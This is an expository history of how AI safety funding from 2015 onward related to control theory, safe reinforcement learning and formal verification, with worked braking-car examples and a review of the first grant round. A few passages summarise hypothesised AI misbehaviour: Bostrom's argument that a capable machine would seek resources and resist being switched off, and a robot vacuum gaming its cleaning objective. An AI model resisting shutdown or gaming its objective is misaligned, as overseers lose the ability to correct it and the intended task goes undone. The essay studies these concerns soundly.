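# Safety Funding and the Boundary Between Control Theory and AI Safety Research, 2015–2026

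## Control theory, safe reinforcement learning and formal verification before 2015

Researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and formal verification worked on safety well before funders offered them money for "AI safety". Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system over time by measuring its state and adjusting its inputs. Engineers use it to keep aircraft level, robot arms on their paths and chemical plants within their operating range. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions.

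In 2015, philanthropists, and soon AI laboratories, began to pay researchers in these fields under the name "AI safety", which had until then belonged mostly to a small group worried about machines far more intelligent than people. Open Philanthropy, which has called itself Coefficient Giving since late 2025, became the largest philanthropic funder. Around 2021 it turned towards large neural networks and language models, and what counted as "AI safety" changed again. Judging whether the money changed the research, or mainly what people called it, requires knowing what the research looked like beforehand.

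### A car, its brakes and a wall

Picture a car driving towards a wall. Its *state* is whatever one has to know now to predict what comes next, in this case the gap to the wall, x, and the speed, v. The *input* is what the controller sets: the brake and the accelerator. The *disturbance* is everything else that acts on the motion, such as a wet road or worn brake pads. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey that puts control and reinforcement learning into one notation, write the whole arrangement in a line:

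next state = f(state, input, disturbance)

*Feedback* means repeatedly measuring the state and choosing the input from the latest measurement. For example, a driver braking toward a wall can watch the gap and press harder if the brakes are weaker than expected. If the driver instead followed a braking schedule worked out in advance, with closed eyes, the car would hit the wall.

A car travelling at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 m/s, with brakes that deliver 8 m/s², it needs 25 m. If it is only 24 m from a wall, it will crash even if it brakes immediately. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because an action can look harmless when the controller takes it and still lead to a state from which no later action avoids disaster. Engineers therefore look for the *safe set*, the states from which the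 controller can still avoid failure indefinitely. For this car, the safe set contains every state with x ≥ v²/16, where x is the distance to the wall in metres.

Suppose the brakes may not deliver 8 m/s², and only 5 m/s² is guaranteed. The stopping distance at 20 m/s becomes 400/10 = 40 m, and the safe set shrinks to x ≥ v²/10. A car 30 m from the wall at that speed would stop in time if the brakes delivered 8 m/s², but would hit the wall at 10 m/s if they delivered only 5. In *robust control*, the designer plans for the worst case by looking for one controller that works for every disturbance or modelling error within a stated bound. The aim is to minimise the highest cost that any such disturbance could cause.

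Brunke and colleagues note that worst-case designs usually perform poorly. The car, for example, brakes 15 m earlier than it has to whenever its brakes are working well. The guarantee also holds only within the assumed bound. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², the car needs 100 m to stop, so the design for 5 m/s² no longer guarantees that it will stop in time.

A system is stable, in the sense that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov defined in the late 19th century, if it stays close to a desired state once it starts near it. This is a separate requirement from avoiding a crash. Lyapunov's test uses a *Lyapunov function*, a number computed from the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. The test does not require solving the equations of motion. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare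 the function to energy that the system keeps losing, like the spring of a wristwatch winding down. For the braking car, speed can serve as the Lyapunov function. Brakes that deliver at least 5 m/s² of deceleration reduce speed by at least 0.5 m/s every tenth of a second, so a car travelling at 20 m/s stops within 40 such steps, or four seconds, however the road varies.

### Computing the safe set and enforcing it

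The car's safe set has a formula, but for most machines the set has to be computed. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this by treating control as a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the worst disturbance at every moment. A function V measures how close to failure the system comes when both sides play perfectly, and the safe set contains the states where V is zero or more. For the car, V is the gap left after full braking on the weakest brakes, x − v²/10. At 20 m/s, V is 10 m for a starting gap of 50 m, zero for 40 m and −10 m for 30 m. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) computes the opposite region, the "backward reachable tube", which holds every state from which the worst disturbance forces a failure within a given time, whatever the controller does.

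The method handles nonlinear motion, disturbances and safe sets of any shape, as the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains, but it needs a lot of computation. It usually works on a grid. With 100 values per variable, the car's two variables give 10,000 grid points, four variables give 100 million, and ten give 10²⁰. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* cites a four-variable system that took three days to compute, and describes exact computation as infeasible for more than five variables. A full model of a small quadrotor helicopter has twelve variables. Researchers in this field therefore spent much of their effort on approximations.

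Once there is a safe set, a *safety filter* can enforce it. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines a safety filter as a supervisory scheme that monitors an autonomous system and adjusts its planned actions when they could end in catastrophic failure. *Physical AI* (2026) divides the job between a monitor, which evaluates each proposed command, and an intervention, which replaces the unsafe ones. The practice is older than these descriptions. Aerospace engineers call it run time assurance, the term Hobbs and Feron use in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Kerianne Hobbs worked on automatic collision avoidance at the US Air Force Research Laboratory from 2011 to 2014.

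For example, a filter might check an untrained driving program's commands ten times a second. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 m between checks. When the gap is 42 m, the program outputs a command to hold speed. The filter passes it because the car would still have a 40 m gap at 20 m/s, which is exactly on the edge of the robust safe set. At the next check, the same command would reduce the gap to 38 m. A car with weak brakes needs 40 m to stop from that speed, so the filter overrides the program and brakes fully.

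If the brakes actually deliver only 5 m/s², the car slides along the edge of the safe set and stops with no margin. If they deliver 8 m/s², the car is back inside the safe set by more than a metre at the next check. The program then regains control and speeds up, and the filter intervenes again. This is why *Physical AI* calls for rules on returning control without excessive switching. It also calls for enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays. For this car, a delay of a tenth of a second pushes the edge out by another 2 m.

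A *control barrier function* protects the same set of states with smoother braking. It limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the set, and the limit tightens as the edge gets nearer. For the margin b = x − v²/10, one such limit is that b may never fall faster, in metres per second, than its own current value in metres. At 20 m/s, the filter then doesn't override the program until the gap is 60 m. It requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s² at 50 m and the full 5 m/s² at 40 m.

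Neither design improves the driving program itself. Brunke and colleagues point out that the filter and the controller usually operate without information about each other, so a learning controller may keep pushing against the constraint and drive badly as a result. A filter also depends on its measurements. If the sensor overstates the gap by 5 m, the filter will let the car get 5 m too close.

For this car, a few lines are enough to prove that obeying the filter keeps it from hitting the wall. While the car brakes at rate a, the gap x shrinks by v metres per second, and the distance it needs to stop, v²/10, shrinks by va/5. The margin between them therefore changes at the rate v(a − 5)/5, which is never negative as long as a is at least 5. A margin that starts at zero or above stays there, so at worst the car stops just as it reaches the wall.

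Formal verification does the same for systems too complex for a quick hand proof to be trusted. Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), verified a controller for streets full of cars that coordinate by radio. Such a design is a *hybrid system*, which mixes discrete decisions (whether to brake) with continuous motion, and the proof has to cover every combination. Later work had much the same purpose. Strauss and Mitsch (2023) formalized a published set of safe-distance rules for self-driving cars in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks each step of a proof, and proved that the rules prevent collisions along the direction of travel.

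The proof for the braking car is correct, but it assumes that a never drops below 5. It doesn't cover ice or a pedestrian who steps out in front of the wall. Perkins and Barto warn more generally that anyone who implements an analytical solution must ask whether the real system behaves enough like the abstract problem.

### Learning by trial and error

Control engineers usually start from a model of the system, while reinforcement learning usually starts without one. In the standard notation, also used in Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent sees a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The states, actions, rewards and discount factor, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, form a *Markov decision process*. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and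 the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, and its early actions are more or less random. Left to itself, an agent that has to learn how late it can brake will learn by braking too late. This does no damage in a simulator, but on a road it can wreck the car. *Safe reinforcement learning* is trial-and-error learning with limits on harm during training, after it, or both. *Safe exploration* is the part concerned with avoiding harm while the agent is still learning.

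One way to write down a limit on harm is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a book of 1999. Besides the reward r, each step now has a cost c, and the problem becomes:

maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to: E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

E is the expected value, the average over all the ways an episode might unfold, and d is the limit. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the same definition in words: an ordinary decision process with constraints on expected cumulative costs. Constrained policy optimisation, a 2017 algorithm, later made this problem popular at the AI laboratories.

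Suppose the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, a crash ends the episode, there is no discounting, and d = 0.1. A policy that crashes in one episode out of ten then exactly meets the constraint. The robust safe set instead guarantees no crash in any episode, as long as the brakes stay within the bound.

Brunke and colleagues sort such guarantees into three levels. At the highest, the system satisfies the constraint at every step; at the middle, it does so with at least a stated probability; and at the lowest, the design only encourages it to. The survey puts limits on expected cost at the lowest level. If the limit d is zero, the gap between the lowest and highest levels closes on paper, because a cost that is never negative and averages zero is zero with probability one. But an agent that has no model and estimates its average cost from experience has to crash to learn the cost of crashing.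 The definition also restricts only the final policy, not the policies the agent tries while learning.

The averaged version is still useful. It requires far less knowledge of the system, and an average is the right thing to limit for quantities such as fuel use or wear. But readers can misunderstand "satisfies the safety constraint" when a paper means one kind of constraint and they assume the other.

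### Safe learning before the safety grants

Researchers were combining learning with safety guarantees by the 1990s. Perkins and Barto cite a 1994 method by Satinder Singh and colleagues that let a robot learn to get around obstacles without collisions, and Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's paper "The first law of robotics (a call to arms)" from the same year. In 2000 Diana Gordon proposed that a learning agent should change its own behaviour only after a model checker, a program that searches all the states a system can reach, had approved the change. Matt Kretchmar's doctoral thesis, also from 2000, combined reinforcement learning with robust control.

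Perkins and Barto restricted the actions available to the agent and left the learning algorithm unchanged. They worked at the University of Massachusetts, where Andrew Barto had helped to found reinforcement learning. In their approach, an engineer designs several controllers by hand so that each lowers the same Lyapunov function, and the agent may only choose among these controllers. Their central theorem is that if every available action lowers the function by at least some fixed amount Δ, then from a starting value L the system reaches its target within L/Δ steps, rounded up. This holds however well the agent is trained, even if it picks actions at random.

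Perkins and Barto tested this on simulated pendulums and robot arms. On one of the arms, the agent under the Lyapunov rule had an average cost of 445 per trial in the first ten rounds of testing, against 2,219 for an unrestricted agent. The worst test trial cost 2,412 with the rule and 244,510 without it. Over the last hundred rounds, however, the unrestricted agent averaged 284 and the restricted one 320. The rule had prevented the disasters but also excluded some of the best solutions, as Perkins and Barto had warned it might. Their method also required someone to know a Lyapunov function for the system in advance, and finding one may be the hardest part of the job for an unfamiliar machine.

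In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) noted that the standard guarantees for exploration hold only if the agent can get from any state to any other. Most learning theory assumed this property, called ergodicity, in passing. Informally, they write, it means that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The assumption fails for most physical machines; a crashed helicopter, for example, can't take off again. They proposed to call a policy safe at level δ if the agent can return home with probability at least δ whenever somebody recalls it.

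This definition differs from a safe set, and Moldovan and Abbeel argue that it has to. When each risky step uses up part of an allowed probability of failure, safety depends on how often the agent visits a state as well as on which states it visits, so the same action in the same state can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known and few theorists expect one. They therefore replaced the condition with a stricter one that a computer can handle, which excludes some safe policies but keeps the guarantee for those that remain.

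Their main test was a simulated rover on a map of real Martian terrain, 2 km by 1 km. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. An explorer with no safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater. After 15,000 steps, it scored 3,214 on a measure of how much it had reduced the uncertainty in the height map. The safe explorer scored 7,680 at a safety level of 98 per cent, 12,660 at 90 per cent and 35,975 at 70 per cent. Even the strictest of these constraints more than doubled the score, because it helped the rover avoid getting stuck. Among the constrained runs, however, scores rose as the safety level fell, and the highest came from a rover allowed a 30 per cent risk of stranding itself. All these guarantees depend on the agent's prior beliefs about the terrain.

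Claire Tomlin's group at Berkeley came from control theory and kept its worst-case analysis. *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, the doctoral thesis of group member Jeremy Gillula, lets a learning algorithm act freely inside a computed safe set and has a controller take over at the edge. The weakness was that an engineer had to guess a bound on the disturbance in advance and would sensibly guess too high, which left the learner a smaller safe set to practise in.

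In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, Gillula and Tomlin (2012) let the system estimate the bound on disturbances from its flight data and recompute the safe set as it went. In the car example, if the data showed that braking deceleration never fell below 6 m/s², the edge of the safe set at 20 m/s would move in from 40 m to about 33 m. They used the method to teach a real quadrotor to hold its altitude, and the learned controller performed better than the one they had tuned by hand.

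Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues presented the next step, *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes*, at a control conference in 2014. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives an estimate together with its uncertainty. Slides by Akametalu (2017) show the quadrotor starting with a controller that does nothing. It drops, the safe controller takes over, the learner begins to experiment, and after about a minute it can roughly follow a trajectory. The slides also note that the system may have learned a poor model of the disturbances. To address this, the group kept testing the model against new data during the flight and adjusted the controller when the data did not match the model.

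By the end of 2014, the ideas existed but the field was small. According to Brunke and colleagues, the literature on safe reinforcement learning grew from tens of publications at the time of its last major review to over a thousand by 2021.

### The other people who said "AI safety"

Hardly any of these researchers called their work "AI safety". Most people who used the term worked elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, used private donations to study mathematical logic and decision theory. The Future of Humanity Institute, founded at Oxford in 2005 by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied threats to human survival. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought their concern to a wide public in 2014.

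Bostrom and others worried about a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything and pursues a goal its makers did not quite intend. Bostrom argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off. If he is right, a small error in the goal could be fatal, and people might not get a second attempt. The technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend was later usually called *alignment*.

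*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces fears of superintelligence to transhumanism and cybernetics, and quotes a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener warning that machines could come to dominate their makers. Wiener had founded cybernetics as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Control engineers and the people who feared superintelligence therefore both drew on ideas with roots in cybernetics, though by 2014 they seldom read each other's work.

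The two groups' problems overlapped somewhat. Human extinction is irreversible, so Moldovan and Abbeel's return condition would explicitly rule it out. But before starting, a control engineer needs a model of how the system moves, a bound on the disturbance and a written description of failure. For the car, these are a braking formula, the figure of 5 m/s² and the position of the wall. The superintelligence group complained that nobody could supply any of them for its problem. It is hard to define "what people would regret" as a region of state space, and a machine cleverer than its engineers might find actions their model leaves out. Anyone who paid a control theorist to work on this problem was betting that the existing tools could be extended to it, or that the problem would become more like controlling a car.

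### Four signs of a boundary

The boundary between AI safety and control theory depends partly on how people define the terms. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", meaning that different communities can cooperate on a loose common understanding of it without agreeing on a definition. For example, a philanthropist and a roboticist can sign the same grant agreement for safety research and each mean something different by "safety". This makes claims about the boundary hard to assess unless they rest on things an outsider can check.

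Papers can be compared by their funding, terminology, problem and venue. Authors usually disclose their funders in the acknowledgements. The terminology is what they call the work, such as "safe exploration", "robust control" or "AI safety". The problem is defined by the system, the constraint and the kind of guarantee they seek. The venue determines who reviews and reads the work. The problem matters most for telling a change of substance from a change of label, because a new funder or a new phrase in the introduction can leave the theorems unchanged.

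Before 2015 the fields were separate by all four signs. The US National Science Foundation funded Perkins and Barto's work on "safe reinforcement learning", which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Moldovan and Abbeel, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, thanked the same foundation, the US Army, the Sloan Foundation and Intel. Gillula and Tomlin published at a robotics conference. All of them asked how a machine with a known way of failing could learn without failing. The superintelligence group had its own donors, wrote largely in books, philosophy journals and technical reports, and asked about machines that did not exist yet. The 2015 research priorities document listed both sets of questions together.

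The funding of control research can change while its subject stays the same. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) is about keeping a learning controller within its constraints, and its title would have been unremarkable in 2012. The work was funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation, the German Academic Exchange Service and an Open Philanthropy AI fellowship, among others.

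## 2015: the first AI safety grants and the research they counted as safety

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The institute, whose president was the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, also published an open letter that month calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind.

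Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million, apparently persuaded by the signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The gift was large for the field. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, so the gift could have funded both for five years.

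### Who paid, and for what

The institute set aside about $6 million of the gift for a first competition. It drew almost 300 applicants, and on 1 July 2015 *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winning teams.

The published totals differ. Tegmark put the total at about $7 million over three years, and the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* gives $7.1 million. Both figures fit the sum of $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later page, gives $6.5 million and does not explain the difference. The institute may never have paid some of the later instalments, because it paid multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, but this is a guess. The "$11M" in the press release includes the $4 million left for later rounds.

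Open Philanthropy read the applications alongside the institute and decided by May that $6 million would leave promising proposals without funding. Musk's terms also required the institute to spend exactly $2 million in each of three years, which made it hard to spend the full budget if it chose any one-year or two-year projects. Extra money from Open Philanthropy solved that problem. Open Philanthropy also saw the competition as the first attempt to pay mainstream academics for AI safety work, and worried that good applicants who were rejected might lose interest in the subject.

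The Future of Life Institute tried to keep ordinary research out through its call for proposals. It limited the grants to work on making AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable, and warned that a good candidate for its money would generally not be a good one for the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the US military's research agency. Applicants had to list their other funding and explain how the project fitted into their existing research.

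But the institute also prioritized near-term problems whose solutions were "likely to be important first steps toward long-term solutions". That left plenty of room for researchers in verification and robotics, since they could describe almost any advance in the reliability of today's machines as a first step toward making later ones reliable.

### The research priorities document

The institute published a list of suitable research topics with the call. The journal version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), divides the topics into short-term and long-term priorities. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Daniel Dewey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

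The short-term half includes economics, law and ethics, but its computer science has four headings:

- Verification: how to prove that a system has certain formal properties.
- Validity: how to make sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not also do something unwanted.
- Security: how to stop outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control: how people can keep meaningful authority over a system once it is running.

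The short-term part of the "control" section is about human supervision of vehicles and weapons, such as how a self-driving car should return control to its driver. The long-term part is about Bostrom's worry that a capable machine would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Russell and colleagues ask for research on "corrigible" systems, which would let people stop or alter them. The section contains little about control theory topics such as feedback, stability or disturbances.

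Russell and colleagues discuss control theory under verification. They call three bodies of work "highly relevant": adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself as it learns about the system it steers; the theory of cyber-physical systems, which combine computers with moving machinery; and the verification of hybrid and robotic systems. They add that this work faces the same difficulty as the verification of AI. A robot's designer knows only part of the surroundings in which it will act, whereas a programmer of ordinary software knows how the machine running it behaves.

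They write the general form of a verification theorem like this:

if the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ

For the car approaching a wall, φ is "the brakes always deliver at least 5 m/s²" and ψ is "the gap never falls below zero". Even with a correct proof, the car can fail its owner in two ways: φ may be false, as it is on ice, or ψ may hold and the result may still be bad. For example, a car that parks 300 m from the wall and never moves again satisfies ψ. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt.

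Robust control handles a false assumption φ by enlarging the bound, so that the theorem covers more roads and worse brakes. It helps much less with a bad specification ψ. Russell and colleagues say that nobody can verify the specification itself, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against. The superintelligence group made this complaint before 2015, and Russell and colleagues restate it in the vocabulary of verification.

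The long-term half keeps the four headings but is much closer to that group's interests, and it repeatedly cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The verification part covers how a system that rewrites itself could prove its new version safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, because a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own consistency and so can't straightforwardly prove that a successor that reasons in the same way is safe. The validity part covers how machines could learn human values, and the security part covers how to contain a system that might itself be the attacker.

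Russell and colleagues make a modest case for spending anything on this half, comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house probably won't burn down. They also report that a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion" but still wanted more research on verifying complex systems.

### The 37 projects

Sorted by main subject, the winners fall into seven groups. A few projects could go in more than one, so the counts are approximate.

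| Field | Projects | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, robustness and security | 8 | Proofs about moving machines and about inference software, accuracy guarantees for probabilistic reasoning, unfamiliar data, errors in image recognition, attacks on learning systems |
| Human preferences, intentions and ethics in machines | 9 | Learning what people want, moral concepts, ethical limits on planning, inferring what a programmer means, robots that explain themselves |
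| Very capable or self-modifying agents | 5 | Correctable agents, self-reference, self-improving systems, brain-like motivation, agents that police other agents |
| Forecasting, strategy and policy | 5 | Timelines, risk models, limits set by computational complexity, priorities for funders, a policy centre |
| Economics and finance | 3 | Taxation under automation, trading algorithms, incentives among many AI systems |
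| Law and professional ethics | 3 | Liability, autonomous weapons, a code of ethics for AI research |
| Conferences and education | 4 | Workshops, a summit on work, a summer school |

The first three rows hold 22 of the 37 projects. The largest grant, which is outside those rows, was for Nick Bostrom's Oxford-Cambridge policy centre. The Future of Life Institute recommended $1.5 million for it, more than a fifth of the total. The four conference and education grants came to about $450,000. The remaining 32 projects, all research, shared roughly $5 million, an average of around $150,000 each.

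None of the 37 projects was in robust control, and none aimed to compute safe sets or build safety filters. The institute's first round funded work in formal verification and statistical machine learning, but very little in control theory. Daniel Weld, whose 1994 paper with Oren Etzioni had called for a "first law of robotics", won a grant for work on planning programs that respect ethical limits.

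### Worst cases, abstentions and certificates

Several of the machine-learning projects nonetheless resembled control theory. Brian Ziebart, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied what happens when the data a program meets in use differ from its training data, as when a driving program trained in sunshine meets snow. Most methods assume that the relationship they learned will carry over. Ziebart assumed only that the new situation agrees with certain statistics of the old one, and planned for the worst case that remains:

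minimise over p: the maximum over q in Ξ of E[ loss(p, q) ]

Here p is the program's prediction, q is a possible truth, and Ξ is the set of all truths that match those statistics. As in robust control, the designer plays against an imaginary opponent who must stay inside a bound, but this opponent picks the answers to a prediction problem instead of pushing on a vehicle. The result also shares a weakness with worst-case controllers, because if Ξ is large, the program can make only very cautious predictions.

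Percy Liang's project at Stanford had a similar worst-case part, and added checks during operation that would detect a broken assumption and switch to a fallback, which is close to how a safety filter works. One of the project's first papers described a program that abstains unless every model consistent with its training data gives the same answer. If one of those models is correct, the program never gives a wrong answer, but it may often abstain.

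Thomas Dietterich, of Oregon State University, wanted to deal with what he called "unknown unknowns", aspects of the world that the designer left out. A control engineer's disturbance bound covers only the kinds of surprise the engineer has thought of. Dietterich proposed to combine anomaly detectors, which flag inputs unlike anything seen before, with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of answers large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The usual guarantee fails when the new data come from a different source than the old, and the detectors were meant to catch such cases. For systems that act, he wanted the agent to rule out unsafe outcomes first, then maximise its reward among the remaining actions.

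Dietterich, a prominent grantee, was also president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society of AI researchers. Etopia News (2015) published his statement welcoming the grants on the association's behalf. He accepted the phrase "safe AI" but objected to press coverage of the dangers of AI, and singled out a CNET article about the grants as misleading.

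Stefano Ermon, at Stanford, worked on probabilistic reasoning, such as estimating how likely a pedestrian is to step into the road. Exact methods are too slow for large problems, and fast approximate ones usually don't guarantee accuracy. Ermon's approach is based on counting. Suppose one wants to count the combinations of a hundred yes-or-no variables that satisfy some conditions. There are too many to list, but adding a random parity constraint, such as "an even number of these fifty variables must be true", removes about half of them. If about 20 such constraints leave almost nothing, there were roughly 2²⁰, or a million, combinations to begin with. A solver only has to check whether any combination remains. As in formal verification, the estimate comes with a certificate, here a proven bound on the chance of a large error.

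The Future of Life Institute's *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems* lists a grant of $100,813 for Alex Aiken's project at Stanford. The plan was to write several standard algorithms for updating beliefs from evidence, state formally what each should compute, and have a machine check the proof that it does. Such proofs are useful because a program with a faulty formula may still give plausible answers, which makes the bug hard to notice. They don't show whether the starting beliefs were sensible. Two other projects dealt with errors in image-recognition networks and deliberate attacks on learning systems. From 2017, researchers in certified robustness used proofs to address these problems.

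The older safety group's projects look quite different from these. Benja Fallenstein's team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed toy models of agents that don't resist correction, and mathematical foundations for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Paul Christiano proposed having a machine act as its operator would have wanted if consulted. Katja Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her forecasting project, AI Impacts, got $49,310, which together with a smaller grant was enough to fund one part-time researcher until September 2016.

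A few projects fell between the two camps. Ramana Kumar wanted to use a theorem prover to build a toy agent that reasons about changes to its own code. Bas Steunebrink's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA also worried about self-improving machines, but argued that proofs rest on idealised assumptions and run into the self-reference problem. The group preferred to let a machine change itself in tiny reversible steps and test each against experience. Russell's project led in 2016 to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine helps a person while still learning what that person wants.

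### Platzer's prover and the aircraft

The project closest to control engineering belonged to André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-wrote the 2011 cruise-control proof. Russell and colleagues had cited Platzer's book on hybrid systems as their reference for cyber-physical systems. The grant was for $200,000, and *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (Kumar, 2016) gives its title as "Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems".

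Testing a hybrid system, with its mixture of separate decisions and continuous motion, can cover only some of the possible sequences. Platzer's prover, KeYmaera, instead works with formulas that contain a small program for the whole system. For the car and the wall, with a decision at least every tenth of a second, the formula is:

x ≥ v²/10 → [ (decide; move)* ] x ≥ 0

The star means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that if the car starts inside its robust safe set, it never passes through the wall, however many times it decides and moves. "Decide" is the rule that the car may hold its speed if x − 0.1v ≥ v²/10 and must otherwise brake at 5 m/s² or more. "Move" is a pair of differential equations, x′ = −v and v′ = −a, which run for up to a tenth of a second or until the car stops.

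No one can check infinitely many rounds one at a time, so the proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no round can make false. Here the invariant is x ≥ v²/10. If the car holds its speed, it covers at most 0.1v metres before the next decision, and the rule has already ensured that it has this much room. If it brakes, the rate of change of the margin x − v²/10 is never negative, as in the earlier hand proof. The invariant therefore stays true in both cases, and since v²/10 can't be negative, x can't be either. The prover needs only the sign of a rate of change, so it never has to solve the equations of motion. A person often has to supply the invariant, which is most of the work when the machine is complicated.

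The group's best-known proof concerned ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to warn pilots of mid-air collisions. Its designers modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for a needless alarm. A computer worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a large table. The advice is good on average under the assumed probabilities, but that doesn't guarantee that every entry is safe.

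Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues published their analysis in the spring of 2015. For each type of advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", they worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid the other aircraft, and used KeYmaera to prove these regions correct. They then compared the regions with the table and found cases in which the system's advice conflicted with the theorem.

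A simplified calculation illustrates such a region. Two aircraft are level at the same height and closing at 800 feet per second, and a near-collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. One pilot is told to climb and accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared until the climb rate reaches 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute). Gaining 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds, during which the aircraft close by about 4,450 feet. The advice is therefore safe if it comes when they are at least 4,950 feet apart. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, the minimum safe distance rises to 8,950 feet. At 7,000 feet, whether the advice is safe depends on the pilot behaviour assumed in φ.

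This proof came before the grant. Kumar quotes Platzer's summary, which cites ACAS X as a past success that had taken "non-negligible effort", and the grant was meant to make the next such proof take less effort. In the first year, the team extended KeYmaera X, the new version of the prover, so that it could replace one part of a formula with an equivalent part wherever it appears, without redoing the surrounding argument. They tried this on parts of the existing ACAS X proof. They also released the prover's source code, used it in an undergraduate course, and published a logic in which a proof is an object that others can check independently.

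All of that is useful for verifying aircraft, but none of it is specific to AI. Platzer's team left building models of AI-based systems to the second year. The first year's work, judged by its problem and its venue (a conference on certified programs and proofs), was the kind of formal verification the group already did, although the funder was new and the title included "AI-based". Platzer had said openly, though, that the project would extend an existing tool, and it made sense to build a faster prover before taking on harder systems.

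### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy published a review of the results of its funding after the projects had run for a year and a half. The main reviewers were Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant, and Dewey, who had helped the institute run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy's staff. Institute staff read the review before publication. The review is surprisingly critical given these ties, though readers should probably discount its praise a little. GiveWell had already disclosed, in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), many friendships and former jobs linking Open Philanthropy's staff to applicants.

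The review repeats the Future of Life Institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or took part in. Both numbers are generous. The institute's list of 43 publications includes working papers, preprints and a technical report from 2013, two years before the grants. The institute says its grants paid for 15 of the workshops, and grantees only attended or spoke at most of the others.

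Open Philanthropy's judgement of the projects, which it gave without naming most of them and with low confidence, was mixed:

- Four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine more were promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened otherwise.
- Six were on policy and strategy. Some of these would probably have gone ahead anyway, and Open Philanthropy would not have wanted to fund them directly.
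- Eight went to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, who would probably have done similar work without the grant.
- Two went to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme, which Open Philanthropy later funded itself.

That makes 13 clear successes out of 37. Even if none of these groups overlap, they cover only 29 projects, so the reviewers put at least eight in no group.

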